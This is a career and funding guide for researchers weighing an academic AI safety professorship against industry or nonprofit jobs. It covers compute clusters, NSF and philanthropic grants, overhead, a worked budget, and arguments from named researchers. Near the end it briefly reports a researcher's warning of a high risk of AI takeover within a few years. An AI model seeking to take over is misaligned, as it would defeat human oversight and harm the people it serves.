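Shared clusters can provide part of the compute that a research group can't afford to buy. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities run at least one local cluster, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). But ten of the clusters admit only particular research groups, and twelve generally require a peer-reviewed proposal. The study reports the clusters' sizes in CPU cores, which are a poor guide to their usefulness for AI.

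The main shared computing resources for researchers in the United States are changing. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of academic computer science. Allen and Taufer report that NAIRR's pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which is now working out how a permanent NAIRR will run. An older NSF programme, ACCESS, approves small requests quickly and reviews large ones competitively, but its current award ends in 2027. A professor who starts in autumn 2027 can't rely on either programme staying in its present form.

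The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has run a GPU cluster for outside safety researchers. Candidates should confirm that the cluster is accepting new groups before including it in a research plan.

### Federal grants

The standard early grant for an American professor is NSF's Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) award. Arizona State University's *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)* lists it at $400,000 over five years. Stanford University tells its faculty that applicants must already hold a tenure-track assistant professorship, or an equivalent post, at the deadline. They can apply once a year, up to three times in total, and cannot have a co-investigator.

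The deadline is the fourth Wednesday of July, which is 28 July in 2027. A professor who starts that August therefore can't apply until July 2028 and is unlikely to receive any money before 2029.

NSF grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the success rate dropped from 26% to 19%. If CAREER applicants had a 19% chance on each of three independent attempts, about 47% of them would win an award.

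The White House proposed a steep cut to NSF for the 2026 fiscal year. NSF's computing directorate still told junior faculty to apply if they had a strong idea and time to write it up. That advice has held up reasonably well. In December 2026, UT News announced that year's winners at the University of Texas at Austin in *13 UT Faculty Members Receive NSF CAREER Awards*.

The programmes around CAREER are less settled. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), the official performing the duties of NSF director promised to invest in early-career researchers, but also to consolidate funding calls. NSF has released 12 new calls worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research, but its call for smaller grants to early-career computing faculty outside the leading research universities is inactive.

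NSF once had a programme specifically for safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF, 2023), which it launched with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It announced $10.9 million for research under the programme. The last deadline was 16 January 2024, and NSF has archived the programme. It gave professors philanthropic money for safety research with the standing of a federal grant, a combination that is now hard to find. Safety researchers can still apply to NSF's general programmes in AI and security, where reviewers will compare them with applicants from across the field.

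### Philanthropic, British and company money

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call suited new professors unusually well. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks, then a decision about two months after the full proposal. The funder planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months, and closed the call in April 2025. It still accepts applications for work that brings people into the field, such as workshops and reading groups, and its *Project Tailwind* seeks founders of new safety initiatives. Neither is well suited to funding a university research group. However, the funder was still supporting academic groups after the call closed, as its $1 million grant to Andriushchenko in 2026 shows, so a short enquiry is worthwhile.

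According to the listing *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences invited researchers worldwide to propose technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI.

The UK government also funds researchers abroad. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of around £450,000 each. Recipients included economists at Yale and MIT who study how incentives and information could help control AI systems. Recipients could also get cloud and API credits and advice from the institute's researchers. The institute planned to give decisions eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. It considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026 but expects to run other academic grants.

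AI companies often give credits instead of cash. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered credits on Tinker, its service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Its suggested topics include whether training can improve a model's defensive cyber skills without making it much better at attacks. A research group can use credits like these in place of GPUs, but it still needs other funding to pay students.

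One small programme is still open to a professor's students, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. It covers compute and conference costs for people who study cooperation among AI systems, but not tuition or living costs.

| Programme | Amount | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF CAREER | $400,000 over five years | next deadline due 28 July 2027 |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million announced for the programme | archived |
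| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | $50,000 to $5 million | closed since April 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, for one to three years | closed since May 2026 |
| UK Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | closed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | up to $50,000 in credits | launched August 2026 |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | $7,000 a year for compute and conferences, $600 for wellbeing | open until 20 December 2026 |

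### Overhead, tenure and dependence on AI money

Federal grants normally pay overhead at a rate the university has negotiated with the government, often more than half of the costs it applies to. Philanthropies that fund AI safety pay much less. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* both limited overhead to 10% of direct costs. Some universities reject such terms or make the department cover the difference. Open Philanthropy was willing to make some awards as gifts, on which some universities charge no overhead, while the Cooperative AI Foundation paid universities through grants. It helps to agree on overhead with the university's research office before applying.

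Grants also count towards tenure. In Allen and Taufer's experience, universities often treat them as a significant sign of research excellence. A CAREER award probably counts for more than its size suggests, because professors in every area of computing know how competitive it is and because it brings in full overhead. A philanthropic grant can be larger and arrive sooner, but a tenure committee may need someone to explain how selective the funder was. It makes sense to look for philanthropic money first, because it can pay for the early papers that make a CAREER proposal convincing, and to apply for CAREER as soon as the rules allow.

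Relying on safety philanthropy alone is risky because much of the money depends on the fortunes of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several major safety donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI, in which case a crash could hit them all at once. OpenAI and Anthropic also support at least one government programme, the Alignment Project. Relying on funding tied to these companies also matters for a professor's independence, particularly if the professor evaluates their models.

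### A worked budget

Suppose a professor wants three PhD students, a postdoc and $50,000 a year for compute. The rates below are round numbers for illustration, and a candidate should replace them with the university's own. Each student costs $80,000 a year, including $25,000 in tuition, and the postdoc costs $100,000 with benefits. The federal overhead rate is 55% and, as is common, doesn't apply to tuition.

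| Yearly cost | Before overhead | With 10% overhead | With 55% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three PhD students | $240,000 | $264,000 | $330,750 |
| One postdoc | $100,000 | $110,000 | $155,000 |
| Compute | $50,000 | $55,000 | $77,500 |
| Total | $390,000 | $429,000 | $563,250 |

At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the compute budget would keep eight GPUs running for about 15 weeks. A company's grant of credits could cover that budget for a year, so credits are useful even though salaries are the largest expense.

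Universities don't normally charge overhead on their own startup money, so a $1 million package would pay for the full group for about two years and seven months. But few professors hire everyone at once. With one student in the first year, two in the second and the full group from the third, the money would last about three years and eight months. If the package expired after three years, the professor would lose the remaining $270,000, so the expiry date deserves as much attention as the total.

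Over five years, this slower plan costs $1.51 million, of which grants must cover $510,000. The professor would need about $560,000 from a funder that pays 10% overhead, or about $740,000 in federal grants. Two months of summer salary each year would raise both figures.

A CAREER award would fall far short of filling that gap, because it provides $80,000 a year and a single student costs about $110,000 including university overhead. A $1 million philanthropic grant with 10% overhead would support the whole group for about two years and four months. At the same rates, CISPA's three staff positions would be worth $1.2 million over five years if PhD students filled them all.

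A doctorate usually lasts longer than a grant, and a student who joins in the professor's third year will still need funding well after the startup money has run out. Before promising anyone a place, the professor should know how the department supports students between grants, which is usually through paid teaching.

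## Deciding between a faculty offer and a job outside the university

A doctoral student in North America may need six years to graduate, and some safety researchers doubt that the field has that long before AI reaches a transformative or dangerous level of capability. David Krueger, who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, was less worried about this when he accepted a tenure-track post at the University of Cambridge. In *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), he argued that the choice between a university and a company depends on a person's timelines (how soon they expect AI to reach that level), on personal fit, and on whether they expect to contribute mainly through their own research or through their influence on students, colleagues and the public.

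Candidates can put off the choice for a while. One reader of Krueger's post objected that a faculty job at a top-20 university is much harder to get than a research job at a company. Another replied that a candidate who fails to get the faculty job can still take the company one, because the two paths differ by only a couple of years of postdoctoral work.

### Students or one's own research

Krueger made a quick guess, without data, that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years and someone in industry about three. He expected the gap to widen as those researchers trained others. He thought most people would have more impact through others than through their own research, except those with a clear research agenda that would advance much more slowly without them.

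One reader thought good research attracts more people to a field than direct mentoring does, because it gives them problems to work on. The same reader thought students could get general supervision in any doctoral programme. Another pointed out that where research depends on large models, a professor's papers might achieve little, and all the impact might come from graduates who join companies. Krueger suggested working with companies, pressing for public funding and studying small-scale versions of the problem.

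The shortage of supervisors is a point in his favour. In late 2025, MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them, so organisations mostly hired people who could already work without supervision. MATS has an interest in this finding, and it calls the study a synthesis of impressions. But 80,000 Hours' career guide, *AI safety technical research*, also attributes the difficulty of getting safety jobs to a shortage of managers.

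A university gives senior researchers longer to supervise people than a company or nonprofit does, and the employers that MATS interviewed often found three-month projects too short to tell whether someone could work independently. These employers gave a lot of weight to assessments from safety researchers they knew, but little to ordinary academic references, because every professor praises their students. A professor with a reputation in safety can therefore do more for a student's career than an equally good professor from outside the field.

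The same employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, as AI takes it over. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who open up new lines of research would become more valuable. A student who starts in 2027 will graduate into that market around 2033, so a professor should let students choose and design projects early, even if this slows the group's output.

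The decision was easier for Krueger because faculty work suited him. He didn't much like coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone, enjoyed managing and giving talks, and didn't want a boss. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, has almost the opposite strengths. He briefly considered applying for a faculty post before he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. In *Career Update* (2025), he explains that he is better at implementing an idea well than at advising someone else on how to do it. A professor with four students has little time to run experiments, so a candidate who would resent giving them up should take that seriously.

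### Access to models and permission to publish

Rowan Zellers, who built systems that combine language and vision, turned down all his faculty offers in 2022 to join OpenAI. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers estimated that building one such system and showing that it scaled could take years of student time and more than $100,000 in compute. Such projects produce papers slowly, but professors need papers to get grants and students need them to get internships. He feared that no academics would still be working on his problems when he came up for tenure about seven years later.

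His account is four years old and comes from outside safety research. He wanted to build large models, whereas much safety research needs only an API or an open-weight model. Carlini had a reason that applies more directly to safety, which was that he could influence the design of frontier models before release if he worked at a company that trains them. Krueger agreed that someone on the project that builds transformative AI would have more influence than a professor, but thought it was hard to predict which project that would be.

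Company researchers may also have less access than outsiders imagine. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, access varies within companies, and some employees report that they have little more than academics do. After a year at Cambridge, Krueger had the impression that large models were clumsy to work with even inside companies, and that leaders steered researchers towards big group projects. A reader familiar with DeepMind replied that staff could reuse one another's tools for common tasks and that leaders mostly didn't dictate projects, but agreed that retraining was very expensive and that projects were larger than at universities.

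When Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls this "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the most advanced models. But he says that their safety teams tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent groups might find strategies that work. Irving is about to start a nonprofit, so he has a stake in this view. If he is right, a professor should look for problems that companies neglect and avoid competing on scale.

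Universities and companies both constrain publication. Universities reward frequent papers, which favours short projects, and peer review is slow for a field that changes monthly. Companies require researchers to get permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided some projects because they expected to be refused. Carlini left DeepMind largely because it had become harder to get papers approved. He expected Anthropic to let him publish safety research, but admitted that he had received assurances that others might not get.

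David Bau, who spent 20 years in industry before becoming a professor, argues in *Freedom and Purpose* (2025) that companies and universities look alike when money is plentiful. In harder times, companies restrict researchers' freedom to protect the business, while professors accept less money to keep theirs. Bau expects such restrictions whenever competition increases. A candidate comparing offers should therefore ask how each employer behaved the last time it was under pressure.

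### Freedom to speak and job security

Krueger wanted to campaign for strict AI regulation, and thought a professor could do this better than a company employee. Professors at leading universities have higher status, and many academics regard employees of large technology companies as compromised. He also doubted that companies would support rules that threatened their main business. The reader who disagreed with him about mentoring found this argument his most persuasive.

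Some employees have since negotiated considerable freedom. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and writer on AI risk, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design its model Claude's character. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says he needs approval to write about his work there but can otherwise write freely, including about AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected some informal pressure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the risk to humanity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed Coxon's view. A new graduate would probably find it harder to get terms like Carlsmith's, and should ask for them in writing.

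Equity is a less obvious influence on what people say. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher company valuation. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. Professors avoid this problem unless their grants come from the same companies or from people who own shares in them.

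Krueger also counted tenure as an advantage, but a new assistant professor doesn't have it yet. Zellers distinguishes the security of a job from the security of a profession. A university can't easily dismiss tenured professors, but they can't easily find another faculty post if conditions get worse, whereas AI researchers in industry can change employers quickly. Krueger did move, leaving Cambridge for the University of Montreal in 2024. His profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists him as an assistant professor, so he presumably still faces a tenure decision.

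### What a six-year delay costs

In 2021, Krueger thought a university career would start to look clearly better within five to ten years, so a person would need to be very confident of short timelines to prefer industry. For a professor who starts in autumn 2027, that would be 2032 to 2037. A year into his Cambridge job, he added that people shouldn't plan only for the timelines they think most likely. If dangerous AI arrives very soon, it may already be too late to prevent a disaster, and effort may achieve more if there is more time.

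Two readers thought this argument supported the opposite conclusion. If the field keeps growing, many more people will be working on safety in 20 years than in five, and each person's contribution will matter less. One reader guessed that work loses a factor of 10 in value for every decade of delay. In this estimate, later work is worth 20 times less because the problem is less neglected, but twice as much because the problem is more tractable. The other reader guessed a factor of 3 to 5.

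If value falls by a factor *F* per decade, work done *t* years from now is worth *F*^(−*t*/10) of the same work done today.

| Delay | Factor of 3 per decade | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80% | 72% | 63% |
| 4 years | 64% | 53% | 40% |
| 6 years | 52% | 38% | 25% |

Suppose a professor trains ten researchers who all begin useful work six years from now. Discounted by a factor of 10 per decade, they are worth about 2.5 people who start today. Discounted by a factor of 3 to 5, they are worth between 3.8 and 5.2. Krueger's industry mentor trains three people in the same period, so the professor is slightly behind the mentor at a factor of 10, the harshest guess, and ahead at the others.

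This comparison understates the case for the university because it assumes that the three people in industry are ready immediately and that students contribute nothing before they graduate. Many students publish useful work after about two years, and European doctorates are often shorter than American ones. But it also leaves out the mentor's own research, and a company job may allow more time for that. Krueger's figures of ten and three were guesses, so the result mainly shows that the delay alone doesn't settle the question.

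Growth in the number of trained people could cancel out the loss. The reader who proposed a factor of 10 accepted that very effective training might achieve this. To offset a factor of 10, the number of active researchers trained by the professor, directly or through former students, would have to double about every three years. To offset a factor of 3, it would have to double about every six years. The loss will be smaller if a shortage of supervisors slows the field's growth, because later work will then be more neglected than these readers assumed.

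Very short timelines would make the loss larger. The readers' guesses don't include the chance that AI makes a student's research irrelevant before it is finished. Someone who puts that chance at 50% over six years would halve the bottom row of the table, to between 13% and 26%.

### The dispute in late 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Nobody who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 would have graduated by then. AI is also doing more of the research itself. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Faster research at companies could make a doctoral project obsolete before it is finished, though the same tools could let a small university group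 do more.

People who share these fears disagree about where to work. In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to researchers at frontier labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. His alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

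The letter is partly a recruitment appeal for LawZero and similar groups, and it doesn't specifically recommend professorships. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, critics of Bengio's technical approach argue that it may arrive too late to matter because frontier capabilities advance so fast and cost so much to match.

Carlsmith had already answered a version of Bengio's argument. He thinks an individual's safety work can do good even at a company that does harm overall. He also thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to share evidence of danger and set an example in testing for it. He took seriously the worry that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, but joined anyway.

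Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, made a similar choice when he announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. He considers a machine learning lab the best place for him to do that work, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. BetaKit describes him as leaving the university, but Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, reports that he is taking leave. A professor on leave can usually return, which makes his move much less risky than a new graduate turning down a first faculty offer.

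Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that the public won't demand limits on AI while it can't see what is happening inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

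These arrangements weaken the claim that only employees can study frontier systems. They don't yet help professors much, because none of the four organisations is a university. A professor who wants this kind of access should look for a part-time role or a joint project with an evaluator, and check beforehand what students would be allowed to publish.

### Pay

Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reports that people with doctorates can earn up to five times as much in corporate research as professors, whose pay averages $155,000. That would be $775,000 at the top of the market, but typical offers are lower.

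| Post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Assistant professor, private US computer science department | $147,000 (median, 2025) |
| Assistant professor, public US computer science department | $129,000 (median, 2025) |
| CISPA tenure track, Germany | from about €82,000 |
| Timaeus, a safety research nonprofit | $70,000 to $140,000 (2025) |
| Corporate AI research | up to about $775,000 |

Equity probably accounts for more of the pay gap than salary does. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Sternlicht puts stipends at around $40,000, which would make that salary about $200,000.

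One of Krueger's readers pointed out that a well-paid researcher can give much of the money away. Someone earning $775,000 a year could pay the $429,000 yearly cost of three doctoral students, a postdoc and their compute, and have more than twice a professor's salary left before tax. Krueger said he had basically ignored salary.

Nonprofits don't always pay better than universities. The salary range Timaeus advertised for 2025 was close to or below the American faculty medians, although 80,000 Hours guessed that academic safety jobs pay less than those at companies and nonprofits.

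### Nonprofits, government and joint appointments

A nonprofit can suit someone who wants to direct research without teaching or waiting for tenure. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, left academia in early 2025 to become director of research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. His group studies how a mathematical theory of learning could help with alignment. But many safety nonprofits depend on a few donors, so a change in one donor's priorities can threaten the whole organisation, whereas a university would normally keep paying a professor's salary.

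Government institutes offer more direct influence on policy. Soon after joining the UK AI Security Institute, Irving helped check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, promises that AI companies made in 2024. He later advised on subjects from evaluation statistics to timelines, and says the institute's researchers have access to very senior decision makers.

A professor can do some of this without resigning. While at Cambridge, Krueger was a research director on the institute's founding team. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that informs and organises the public about the risks of AI. His profile on Manifund, a funding site, lists him as both Evitable's chief executive and a professor. He also received a chair from CIFAR in 2025. His career fits his original argument that a professor is well placed for advocacy, though running a nonprofit must leave less time for students,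 who were his first reason for choosing a university.

Joint appointments with companies may be getting harder to arrange. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to let some established academics keep part-time university posts. Professors who spoke to Sternlicht disagreed about whether this had changed, and one at New York University said companies now offer millions of dollars for full-time commitment. New professors have less bargaining power than the established academics who held most of these joint appointments.

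New professors often accept a faculty post and spend a year in industry before starting it. Zellers says this is very common in his area and that the professor can recruit students during that year. He decided against it because he suspected he would never leave the company, and the university would have held a post for him that it could have offered to someone else. Carlini chose a company partly because he could leave after two months without harming anyone, whereas he would have felt bound to stay at a university for at least two or three years. A candidate who wants to defer should get the start date in writing and confirm that neither the tenure clock nor the period for spending startup money starts before they arrive.
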